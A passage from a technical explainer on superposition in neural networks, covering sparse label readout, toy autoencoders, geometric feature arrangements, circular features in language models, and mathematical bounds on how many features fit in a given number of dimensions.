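The limit of *d* attributes applies only if all 2^*p* combinations must be readable. Sparsity reduces both the number of states and the number of regions needed. Of the 1,024 combinations of ten attributes, only 56 have at most two present, and five dimensions are enough to read all 56.

In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) study classifiers that can attach several labels to one input. They prove that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to read every combination of at most *k* active labels, however many labels there are in total.

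Their construction can be pictured as a circle with the *m* labels placed around it. The readout for the label at angle *t* is

(1, cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*, …, cos *kt*, sin *kt*),

which has 2*k* + 1 entries. Its dot product with an embedding is a sum of waves with up to *k* cycles around the circle, and the embedding sets the size of each wave. Such a sum can cross zero up to 2*k* times. It can therefore be positive at any *k* chosen labels and negative at all the others.

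Grivas, Vergari and Lopez apply this to MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records with 8,921 possible medical codes and at most 80 on any one record. Reading every combination of up to 80 codes takes 161 dimensions. If a record could have any number of codes, it would take thousands.

However, the regions become tiny. With one active label out of 8,921 spaced evenly around the circle, the active label's score can exceed its neighbour's by only about 0.00000025 of the wave's height, so a little noise in the embedding could change the answer.

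Ordinary training also doesn't reliably find a good arrangement. Grivas and colleagues trained a standard output layer with 50 dimensions on the hospital records and found one test record whose combination of seven codes the layer could not predict for any input, even though 15 dimensions are in principle enough for every combination of seven codes. Fixing the readouts to the wave pattern guarantees that the layer can predict the sparse combinations. On their benchmarks, a layer with these fixed readouts matched the standard layer's accuracy with up to half as many trainable parameters.

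Unlike in the orthogonal geometry, the embedding for two labels in this way around the limit is generally not the sum of the embeddings for each label alone, so a network could not form a new combination just by adding the parts it already has. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that if the embedding must be a sum of more feature directions than there are dimensions, recovering the parts exactly takes non-linear inference that exploits sparsity.

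## Small networks that store more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network that recovers sparse features from fewer dimensions than there are features, using a single non-linear step. They knew of no clear demonstration that networks store features in superposition, though earlier researchers had suggested it. They generated the training data themselves, so they knew every feature in it, which nobody does for a language model.

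### The network and its data

The network is an *autoencoder*, which learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. Its input is a list of *m* feature values, z₁ to zₘ. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The narrow layer has *d* dimensions and holds the activation x, which is again the sum of the representation vectors aᵢ, each scaled by its feature's value. The output for feature i is

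ReLU(aᵢ · x + cᵢ).

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The constant cᵢ is called a *bias*. If the network does not store a feature, the bias lets it output the feature's average value. For a stored feature, a negative bias removes small amounts of interference.

The weights are "tied": the same vector aᵢ both writes and reads feature i. Elhage and colleagues chose this to leave no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors over all features, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

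Without the ReLU, the network always stored the *d* most important features, each in its own dimension, and ignored the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them by using non-orthogonal directions, first for the less important features.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, +1 and −1, so that the activation is z₁ − z₂. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.7, reading the activation along the two directions gives 0.7 and −0.7. The ReLU turns the −0.7 into 0, so both outputs are correct. Without the ReLU, the −0.7 would remain as an error. If both features are active with value 1, they cancel, and the network outputs zero for both.

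Opposite directions are worth this risk if they produce less error than ignoring one of the features. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability *q*. If the network ignores one, its best output for that feature is the feature's average, which gives an expected squared error of *q*/3 − *q*²/4. With opposite directions and no bias, errors occur only when both features are active. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the total expected error is *q*²/3. This is lower than the error from ignoring a feature when *q* is below 4/7, and about a ninth of it at *q* = 0.1.

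Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The best arrangement changed abruptly from one option to another, and they compare this to a phase change such as freezing. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a similar all-or-nothing pattern in a related toy model with 1,000 features, where the lengths of the representation vectors clustered near 0 and 1. More frequent features tended to have longer vectors.

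### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To see how features share a larger number of dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they made the features sparser, the number of dimensions per stored feature fell from 1, but it stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. In that range, the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

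The packing might pause at this point for a geometric reason. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most 2*d* directions if no two have a positive dot product, and *d* opposite pairs reach that limit. With more than 2*d* features, some must interfere positively with others, and the ReLU alone can't remove positive interference.

Elhage and colleagues also calculated how much of a dimension each feature receives. They divided the squared length of the feature's vector by the sum of the squared projections of all the vectors, including its own, onto its direction. The results clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular arrangement of vectors. One such arrangement is the square antiprism, which is roughly a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees.

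| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Other readings when one feature is active at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 for neighbours, −0.81 for the others |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Some positive, some negative |

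A larger network combines many such groups in orthogonal subspaces, so features interfere only with others in their own group.

With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, the network stored more features as sparsity increased. When all five were always active, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Gradient descent often missed the best arrangement in such small spaces, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the result with the lowest loss.

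### What the pentagon gets wrong

Levine's five directions, each of length 1 and spaced 72 degrees apart, represent features A, B, C, D and E in order. If only A is active, with value 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A bias of −0.31 brings B and E down to zero, but it also lowers A to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening all the vectors. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, A's reading returns to 1 and its neighbours' readings stay at zero. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained also departed from length 1 to compensate for the bias. The correction is exact only when A has the value 1; at a value of 0.5, its reading would be 0.28.

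Suppose that A and C, which are not neighbours, are both active with value 1, and the vectors again have length 1. Their sum is 0.62 times the direction of B, which lies between them. The readings are 0.62 for B, 0.19 for A and C, and −0.5 for D and E. Adding the bias of −0.31 leaves only B positive, so the network outputs B, which is inactive, and misses A and C.

The activation is the same as if B alone were active with value 0.62, so no decoder that reads only this vector can tell the two cases apart. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a general risk when more features are active than the arrangement can handle.

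If two neighbours are active instead, the bias lowers their readings from 1.31 to 1.00 and the other three readings are negative, so no false feature appears. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours, and the other five each produce a false feature.

This can persist through training because training minimises the average error. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, exactly one is active on 33% of inputs, and exactly two non-neighbours are active on only 3.6%. Storing five features instead of four causes errors on particular combinations of active features, so testing the readings one feature at a time would not reveal the problem.

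Interference also makes a network vulnerable to deliberate attack, because small changes to several inputs can add up and distort the value read for another feature. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Interference that helps

The damage depends on which features occur together. If A and C often occur together, B's direction should not lie between theirs. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks placed features that occur together along orthogonal directions if there were enough dimensions, and side by side if there were not. Features that never occur together tended to be placed opposite each other. When dimensions were very scarce, two correlated features merged into one direction that represented roughly their average.

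Ordinary text has many such correlations between words. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues at Imperial College London trained the same kind of autoencoder on real text and found that interference between correlated words can be *constructive*, meaning it makes a reading more accurate.

If two words always appear together, a network can give both the same direction and a length of 0.71, so that the squared length is 0.5. When both words are present, the reading for each is 0.5 from the word itself plus 0.5 from the other, which gives the correct value of 1. If only one word appeared, both readings would be 0.5, whichever word it was.

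The same can work for many words at once. If the feature values vary in only *d* independent ways, a network without a ReLU can reproduce all of them from *d* dimensions, even if there are far more than *d* features. After the average values have been subtracted, the interference in the reading of feature i is then

(1 − |aᵢ|²) zᵢ,

where |aᵢ| is the length of its representation vector. The interference is proportional to the feature's own value, so it adds exactly what the shortened vector leaves out.

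The shared solution also needs much smaller weights. If the network stores each feature separately and filters out interference with the ReLU, every vector needs a length of about 1, and the squared lengths add up to about *m*. In the shared solution, they add up to only *d*. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000. *Weight decay*, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours the shared solution. So does a tight bottleneck, where *d* is much smaller than *m*.

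The Imperial team first tried this on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, as those between months of the year might. Trained on the same data each time, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it mostly placed them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

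### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

The main experiment used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its vocabulary was the 10,000 most common words left after removing words such as "the" and "of". Each training example recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. There were about 1.6 million training examples and 180,000 validation examples.

With 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the team added weight decay. The cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology.

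The months formed a circle in calendar order. In Wikipedia, "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". The circle appeared both in the word counts and in the vectors that a network with 1,000 dimensions learned. A decoder without a ReLU could recover the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal.

For some words, most of the reading came from context. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was near zero, but the network recovered it much better in real passages, with an R² above 0.5. In 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reading. Those words also raise the reading when "Beatles" is missing, but the bias and the ReLU then suppress it. Constructive interference and filtering can therefore act on the same feature.

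This arrangement makes the network more accurate on expected combinations of words but less accurate on unusual ones. "Christmas" by itself produced an output of about 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1. In many passages, words such as "December" supplied part of the rest, but they are missing when a passage mentions Christmas among unrelated words.

### Overlap without shared meaning

An overlap between two directions may be unavoidable noise, as in the pentagon, but it may also help the network reproduce words that tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap because Wikipedia mentions the two words together, even though they don't mean the same thing and neither is a kind of the other.

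The amount of overlap also depends on how many dimensions the network has. As the team increased the number of dimensions, the directions of the months became almost orthogonal, while those of the Roman numerals still overlapped. The months were as related as before, but they are common words, and the larger network had enough dimensions to store them separately. Orthogonal directions are therefore not evidence that two concepts are unrelated, either.

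Words that the network hardly represented, with an R² below 0.3, still lay in the right clusters. For example, the network represented that a passage was about medicine, but not which of the rarer medical words it contained. A direction labelled with one of those words would therefore respond mostly to the topic.

### From toy networks to language models

Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to large models, because it would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. They are much less sure about the geometry, which they say may be "too elegant to be true". The regular shapes appeared in networks trained only to reproduce their input, mostly with independent features. A language model predicts the next token, and may use a feature without having to reproduce its value. It may also read a feature along a different direction from the one used to write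 it. The toy results therefore don't show how many features a language model stores, or that any of them form regular shapes such as pentagons.

The toy networks showed that superposition can be useful for computation as well as storage. Computing an absolute value normally takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features, and the networks did this approximately for more features than they had neurons.

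To get closer to language models, the Imperial team trained a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions on the same Wikipedia text. Related words again formed clusters in its residual stream, and the months again formed a circle. But the team had trained the transformer to list the words that had appeared so far, a task much closer to the autoencoder's than to ordinary language modelling.

### Features with more than one dimension

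Circles do occur in models trained to predict text. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for them by grouping similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

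Some features may have several dimensions. Such a feature would add a vector from a plane or a slightly larger subspace to the activation, rather than a multiple of one direction. The activation would still be a sum of separate contributions, so superposition would work much as it does for one-dimensional features, but with nearly orthogonal subspaces instead of nearly orthogonal directions.

Any two one-dimensional features also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to distinguish such a pair from a single two-dimensional feature. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude may be reducible, if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A position on a circle can't be split this way, because each coordinate restricts the other.

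But this definition describes only how points are distributed, and the Wikipedia experiment produced a circle by compressing twelve ordinary features, one for each month. To test whether a model uses a circle, researchers have to change its activations. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

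The shape of a representation alone is poor evidence of what a model does. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, but GPT-2 answered only 8, although it has the circle too. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also cites later work by Feucht and others in which a model represents cyclic concepts in a circle but does not compute with it.

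Other shapes come from the task rather than from co-occurrence. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a small network trained to predict the compass direction of one US city from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated, but the network still learned a map. Two linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been fitted on, with an average R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. A larger value along either direction indicates a different place rather than a stronger presence of the same place.

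### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the weekday circle worked like this map, points between two days should also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea further, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict a train's departure hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large steps along a direction outside the circle's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

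Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps between days either. The activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. In web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

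Gupta and colleagues also steered the model around the circle from an early layer. Its output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Part of this pattern came from the output scores for the names of the days, and researchers don't yet know how reliably such flat regions mark the states a model normally uses. Weekdays are also unusually discrete, and they did not test continuous concepts such as colour, for which the points in between may well have a meaning.

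## A million features in 4,096 dimensions

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues had at most a few hundred features. A language model may have millions, which is too many to sort into pairs and pentagons, but the interference among them is easy to estimate. For example, a residual stream with *d* = 4,096 dimensions might represent *m* = 1,000,000 features. If these features combined freely, they would need a million dimensions, one each, like freely combining attributes in an image encoder. The number of features active at once, *k*, is therefore what matters.

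### Interference in a random code

Suppose every feature has a random representation vector of length 1, and we read each feature along its own direction. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√*d* = 1/64 in size, and it can be positive or negative.

When *k* = 100 features are active with value 1, the reading of any inactive feature is the sum of 100 small overlaps. Many of them cancel, so the sum grows with √*k* and is typically about 10/64, or 0.16, compared with about 1 for an active feature. But nearly a million features are inactive, and the largest of a million draws from a bell curve lies about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, so the largest false reading is about 0.76. Interference also lowers some true readings, and the weakest of the 100 is typically about 0.61.

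| Active features | Typical interference | Largest false reading | Weakest true reading | Inactive features above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.87 | Almost never any |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.75 | About 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.61 | About 690 |

With 20 active features, a threshold of 0.5 on the readings separates active features from inactive ones on nearly every input, but no threshold does this when 100 are active. A threshold of 0.5 would then usually detect all 100 active features, along with about 690 inactive ones.

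The total number of features matters much less. Increasing it from a million to a billion would raise the largest false reading at *k* = 100 only from 0.76 to about 0.95. Each feature's strength has a larger effect, since a feature active at 0.3 would be lost among the false readings even with only 20 others active.

### How many dimensions are enough

The table describes typical sets of active features. Mathematicians have studied three versions of the problem, which differ in whether the decoder must be linear and whether it must work on every input. Their results give the number of dimensions up to a constant factor, written as "of order" some expression.

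The first comes from compressed sensing and allows any decoder. Garg and colleagues restate a classic theorem that, with *d* of order *k* log(*m*/*k*), some arrangement of directions allows exact recovery of every list of *k* feature values. Among all the lists of values that would produce the activation, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

This works because the decoder compares whole sets of features that could explain the activation. A dot product tests one feature at a time, so it doesn't show whether a reading of 0.76 comes from that feature or from the combined effect of 100 others. Matching pursuit, a simpler non-linear method, finds the feature with the largest reading, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and recomputes the readings. Each correct subtraction removes some interference from the remaining readings.

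Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can perform iterative decoding of this general kind. A model might therefore use features that no single dot product can read, though decoding them would take more layers. A model can also compensate for interference by changing how strongly it writes each feature. If a feature with value 1 would be read as 0, writing it at strength 2 corrects the reading, although this changes the other readings too. In simulations, Vompa found that adjusting all the strengths together made active features easier to separate from inactive ones.

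### Linear reading on every input

If the decoder must be linear and must work for every set of *k* active features, *d* has to grow roughly with *k*². Garg and colleagues show that order *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough. They use random directions and make every overlap smaller than ε/*k*, where ε is the largest acceptable error, so *k* overlaps add up to less than ε even if they all have the same sign. Random overlaps shrink only as 1/√*d*, so making them *k* times smaller takes *k*² times as many dimensions.

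The worst input produces much larger false readings than a typical one. In the random code, the 100 features that overlap most with any inactive feature have an average overlap of about 4/64, so activating them all gives the inactive feature a reading of about 6.2. Even 20 well-chosen features can produce a false reading of about 1.35.

Better directions cannot avoid this growth. Garg and colleagues prove that *d* must be at least of order

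(*k*² / log *k*) × log(*m*/*k*).

The proof uses a table whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ · aⱼ, the response of feature i's probe vector to feature j's representation vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others small. The table has rank at most *d*, so every row is a combination of at most *d* rows. Alon proved that a table with ones on its diagonal and too low a rank must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal.

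A single large entry does little harm, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large enough subset of features, each of which must contain an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for some probe to respond to at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of these responses have the same sign, and an input that activates those *k* features makes the probe's reading wrong.

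Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't change this growth rate. If a neuron's output is positive exactly when a feature is present, its dot product before the ReLU must already separate presence from absence. The ReLU can remove small interference from a reading, as it did in the toy networks, but it cannot separate cases whose dot products overlap.

A carefully designed code does better than a random one. One such code arranges the 4,096 entries of the stream in a 64 × 64 grid and represents each feature by a curve that passes through one entry in each column. The curves are polynomials of degree three or less over the finite field with 64 elements. There are 64⁴ of them, or about 16.8 million, and any two meet in at most three columns. If the entries on a curve are 1/8 and the rest are 0, each vector has length 1 and no two overlap by more than 3/64. Any ten active features then add at most 30/64,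 or about 0.47, to another feature's reading, so the code is safe on every input with up to ten active features.

### Linear reading on nearly every input

A network might not need to handle every combination. Vompa analyses a weaker guarantee, in which the set of active features is fixed first and the directions are then drawn at random. Without noise, every reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

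*d* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*m*/δ).

The number of dimensions needed now grows with *k* instead of *k*², because the overlaps partly cancel and their sum is about √(*k*/*d*). For an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, 20 active features need about 3,060 dimensions, and 100 need about 15,300. The formula allows 26 active features in 4,096 dimensions.

Its proof uses a conservative inequality, but the result is not far from the bell-curve estimate of about 13,100 dimensions for 100 features. Vompa also simulated codes with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. As failures became rarer, the bell-curve estimate came closer to the observed failure rate.

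The guarantee also applies to a mix of inputs fixed before the directions are drawn, so a random code fails on at most 1% of those inputs on average. A trained network instead adapts its directions to the features that occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", so it may do better than a random code on common combinations and worse on unusual ones. Vompa calls the connection between these bounds and real language models speculative.

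### What the formulas give for this example

With *m* = 1,000,000 and *k* = 100, the formula for non-linear recovery gives about 920 dimensions, and the lower bound for linear recovery on every input gives 20,000. Neither figure is an actual requirement, because the constant factor in each formula is unknown and is set to 1 here. The 920 also depends on using natural logarithms, since base-2 logarithms would give 1,330.

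Another problem with the 20,000 is that Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound only for errors greater than √5 × *k*^1.5/√*m*, which here is about 2.2, more than twice the value of an active feature. They consider this condition unimportant because they mainly have in mind *k* of order log *m*, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. With 20 active features, the error only has to exceed 0.2.

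The upper bound has an explicit constant, but the constant is too large for the bound to be useful in this example. The formula gives about 2.2 million dimensions for random directions with overlaps below 0.005, but one million would be enough to give every feature its own dimension.

4,096 dimensions are too few for linear recovery on every input with 100 active features. If errors of up to 0.5 are allowed, the diagonal entries in the table of responses are at least 0.5. The squares of all the entries in a table of rank at most *d* must then add up to at least (*m*/2)²/*d*, which is about 61 per row for *d* = 4,096. But if no 100 features may add up to a false reading of 0.5, almost every entry in a row must be 0.005 or less, so the squares in a row add up to at most about 28. Both bounds can hold only if *d* is at least about 9,000, whatever the representation and probe vectors.

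| Guarantee for *k* = 100 | Order of growth | Constants set to 1 | Known for an error below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any decoder, every input | *k* log(*m*/*k*) | 920 | 4,096 are enough if the constant is at most about 4.4 |
| Linear decoder, 99% probability | *k* log *m* | 1,380 | 15,300 are enough |
| Linear decoder, every input | Between (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) and *k*² log *m* | 20,000 to 138,000 | At least 9,000 are necessary, and 160,801 are enough |

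The figure of 160,801 comes from a larger version of the grid code, with 401 rows, 401 columns and polynomials of degree two or less.

### Separate directions for writing and reading

The random code and the grid code use each feature's representation vector as its probe vector, but a separate probe can remove interference, as in the earlier example of French and questions. Feature i's reading is the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all features j, so interference comes from the overlap between the probe bᵢ and the other features' representation vectors, not from overlap among the representation vectors themselves.

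Take two representation vectors with a cosine of 0.5, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.5, 0.866). The probes

b₁ = (1, −0.577) and b₂ = (0, 1.155)

separate the features exactly. If the features have the values 0.8 and 0.4, the activation is (1.0, 0.346). The probes return 0.8 and 0.4, while reading along a₁ and a₂ would give 1.0 and 0.8.

Overlap makes the readings more sensitive to noise because the probes have to be longer. These two probes have length 1.155, so random noise in the stream causes an error about 15% larger than it would with orthogonal directions. If the representation vectors had a cosine of 0.99, the probes would need a length of about 7, and the error would be about seven times as large as with orthogonal directions.

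A million features in 4,096 dimensions can't all have exact probes, but their representation vectors can still overlap heavily. Garg and colleagues prove this with a construction that has a simple form here. The million random directions fill the first 4,094 entries. Entry 4,095 is 3 in every representation vector and 0 in every probe vector, and entry 4,096 is the reverse. All the products bᵢ · aⱼ stay the same, because each added 3 is multiplied by a zero in the other vector. But any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probe vectors, while a feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only 0.1.

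### Does crowding make features nearly orthogonal?

This construction shows that features can outnumber dimensions without being nearly orthogonal. Having more features than dimensions only means that they cannot all be exactly orthogonal, and a million directions could all point nearly the same way. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) makes the common inference that near-orthogonality is required. It notes that sparse autoencoders have found millions of features in a model with far fewer dimensions, and concludes that "they must necessarily be arranged near-orthogonally".

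The conclusion also requires that each feature can be read accurately and that the vectors are not too long. Garg and colleagues show that if no representation or probe vector is longer than 1 and the error is at most 0.01, two representation vectors can have a cosine of at most about 0.15. With an error of 0.1, the limit rises to 0.55, and with an error of 0.5 there is no limit.

Measuring the overlaps in a real model would be better than inferring them. Guha uses a model's token embeddings to estimate how much overlap the model tolerates. The estimate is the average cosine between pairs of embeddings plus two standard deviations. For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this gives 0.0645.

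To turn the estimate into a number of features, Guha optimised sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors to make the largest overlap in each set as small as possible. The results closely fitted the formula

*m* ≤ *d* × exp(*d*ε²/1.293),

where ε is now the largest overlap. A version with more fitted constants allows about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. The optimisation itself is informative about how tightly vectors can be packed. Extended far beyond the tested sizes, the formula suggests that a million directions in 4,096 dimensions need not overlap by more than about 0.042. Random ones would have a largest overlap of about 0.11.

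But the formula requires the largest overlap, which the embedding estimate doesn't give. In a bell curve, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the average. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 12 million pairs of tokens.

Testing Guha's method on the random code shows that it cannot determine how many directions a space holds. The cosines between a million random directions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's estimate for them is 0.031. The formula then gives a limit of about 86,000 directions, although there are a million. A billion random directions would have the same estimate and the same limit.

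Guha also argues that training packs embeddings more tightly than chance, because a formula for random vectors would allow only 277 directions at an overlap of 0.0645. This again compares a largest overlap with a two-standard-deviation cut. By the two-standard-deviation measure, random directions overlap half as much as the embeddings of Llama 2 7B, as expected, since related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" have similar embeddings.

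Guha's estimates are above 0.2 for several models, including both GPT-OSS models, and he takes an average cosine well above zero as evidence that the embeddings do not use superposition. But a component shared by all the embeddings would also raise every cosine, as the entry of 3 does in the construction above, without making the tokens harder to tell apart. Subtracting the average embedding before measuring the cosines would remove that shared component.

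Guha acknowledges that the two-standard-deviation threshold is a rule of thumb and that small changes to it can shift the result by orders of magnitude. The step from embeddings to features is also a hypothesis, and Guha suggests testing it on the residual stream in later layers. Until someone does, the 40 million figure is an untested estimate of how many features the model can hold.

### An account based on signs

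In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) give a rival account that uses only whether each entry of the residual stream is positive or negative, with no special directions. They represent a concept as a set of entries with expected signs, and score an activation by the share of those entries whose signs match.

The method requires no training. In four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, it detected nearly all of 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions, from single tokens, with an average AUC of at least 0.995. (AUC is the chance that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random non-example.) In running text, the average AUC was 0.82 to 0.96. When the researchers replaced every entry of the final state with +1 or −1 according to its sign, the models kept 56% to 94% of their top-five accuracy, which is how often the correct next token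 is among a model's five most likely predictions. Shuffling the signs among the entries reduced this accuracy to zero.

The signs also affect the output. Reversing a concept's signs near the end of the network lowered the scores of its tokens, while reversing the same number of random entries had little effect. In one model, the sign method slightly outperformed the best single feature of a sparse autoencoder on held-out single tokens, with an AUC of 0.990 against 0.971.

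Much of this is compatible with superposition. Counting matching signs is equivalent to taking a dot product between the signs of the activation and a probe whose entries are +1, −1 or 0. Superposed features also remain largely detectable without magnitudes. Suppose 100 random directions with entries of ±1/64 are active. An active feature's reading is 6.4 standard deviations above the average reading of an inactive one, and still about 5.1 above it after every entry of the activation is replaced by its sign. Nalagatla and colleagues found that in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, matching signs detected 88% to 100% of the stored features, as many as projecting onto the features' own directions did. They state that their results do not refute superposition.

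Their argument about capacity is weaker. A concept's pattern can specify a positive sign, a negative sign or neither for each of *d* entries, which gives 3^*d* − 1 possible patterns. They conclude from this that concepts need not compete for directions, but the number counts the patterns a reader could look for, not how many could be present together. Four two-valued neurons have 80 such patterns but only 16 states. If the patterns of two active concepts specify opposite signs for the same entry, at least one of them won't match there. Most of the concepts also come from tokens presented one at a time, which avoids much of the interference that many active features cause.

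Nalagatla and colleagues found structure that the random code would not predict. With 100 random features active, a single entry has the sign that any one of them contributes only about 54% of the time. In their tests, the best single entry for a concept had an average score of 0.85 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect separation. They could detect almost no concepts in untrained networks, so training must have produced this structure. Individual entries may therefore be more meaningful than the freedom to rotate the stream suggests, although part of the effect could come from testing isolated tokens. Repeating the tests after a random rotation of the stream would show how much the effect depends on the original entries.

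### Storing features and computing with them

All these results concern how many features a vector can hold. A sceptic can object that the same activation is just 4,096 numbers that summarise the input. Describing it in terms of a million features is useful only if the network uses those features separately.

Garg and colleagues raise the related difficulty that a layer has only as many probes as neurons, so an MLP layer with 16,384 neurons cannot read a million features one by one. Each neuron has to respond to many features, and the layer has to compute something useful from the mixtures. The networks that computed 100 absolute values with 40 neurons show that this is possible on a small scale.

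A harder task for a layer is to detect, for every pair of features, whether both are active. Each neuron can add up a random selection of features, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, so its output is zero unless at least two of those features are active. To check a particular pair, a later layer averages the outputs of the neurons whose selections include both features. If few features are active, the average is about 1 when both are present and close to 0 otherwise.

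With about *d* neurons, each must read at least 1/√*d* of all the features, or many pairs of features will have no neuron in common. But a neuron can't read too many, because the features are in superposition and each one it reads adds interference. With a million features and *d* = 4,096, each neuron would read 1/64 of the features, or about 15,600. Each active feature that the neuron doesn't read would then cause an error of about √(15,600/4,096), or 2, which is larger than the signal.

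The construction works only while *m* is below about *d*^1.5, ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of *k*. At *d* = 4,096 that is about 262,000 features. A million features would need about 10,000 dimensions and as many neurons, which is far fewer neurons than the half a trillion pairs of features, but far more dimensions than storage alone requires.

Detecting every pair is a uniform task, so random connections are good enough. If the layer has to do something different with each feature, its weights must also encode what to do. Consider a layer that replaces each of the million features with another, according to some arbitrary list. There are 1,000,000! (a million factorial) such lists, so specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so storing this list alone would take an average of more than one bit per weight.

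Such a list generally takes about *m* log₂ *m* bits, and a square weight matrix has *d*² weights. If each weight can hold only a fixed number of bits, *d* must be at least of order √(*m* log *m*) for the matrix to encode the list. Storing the features requires *d* only of order log *m* when the number of active features is fixed, so doubling *d* roughly squares the number of features that fit but only quadruples the number of weights available to act on them.

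## Transformers trained on data with known independent parts

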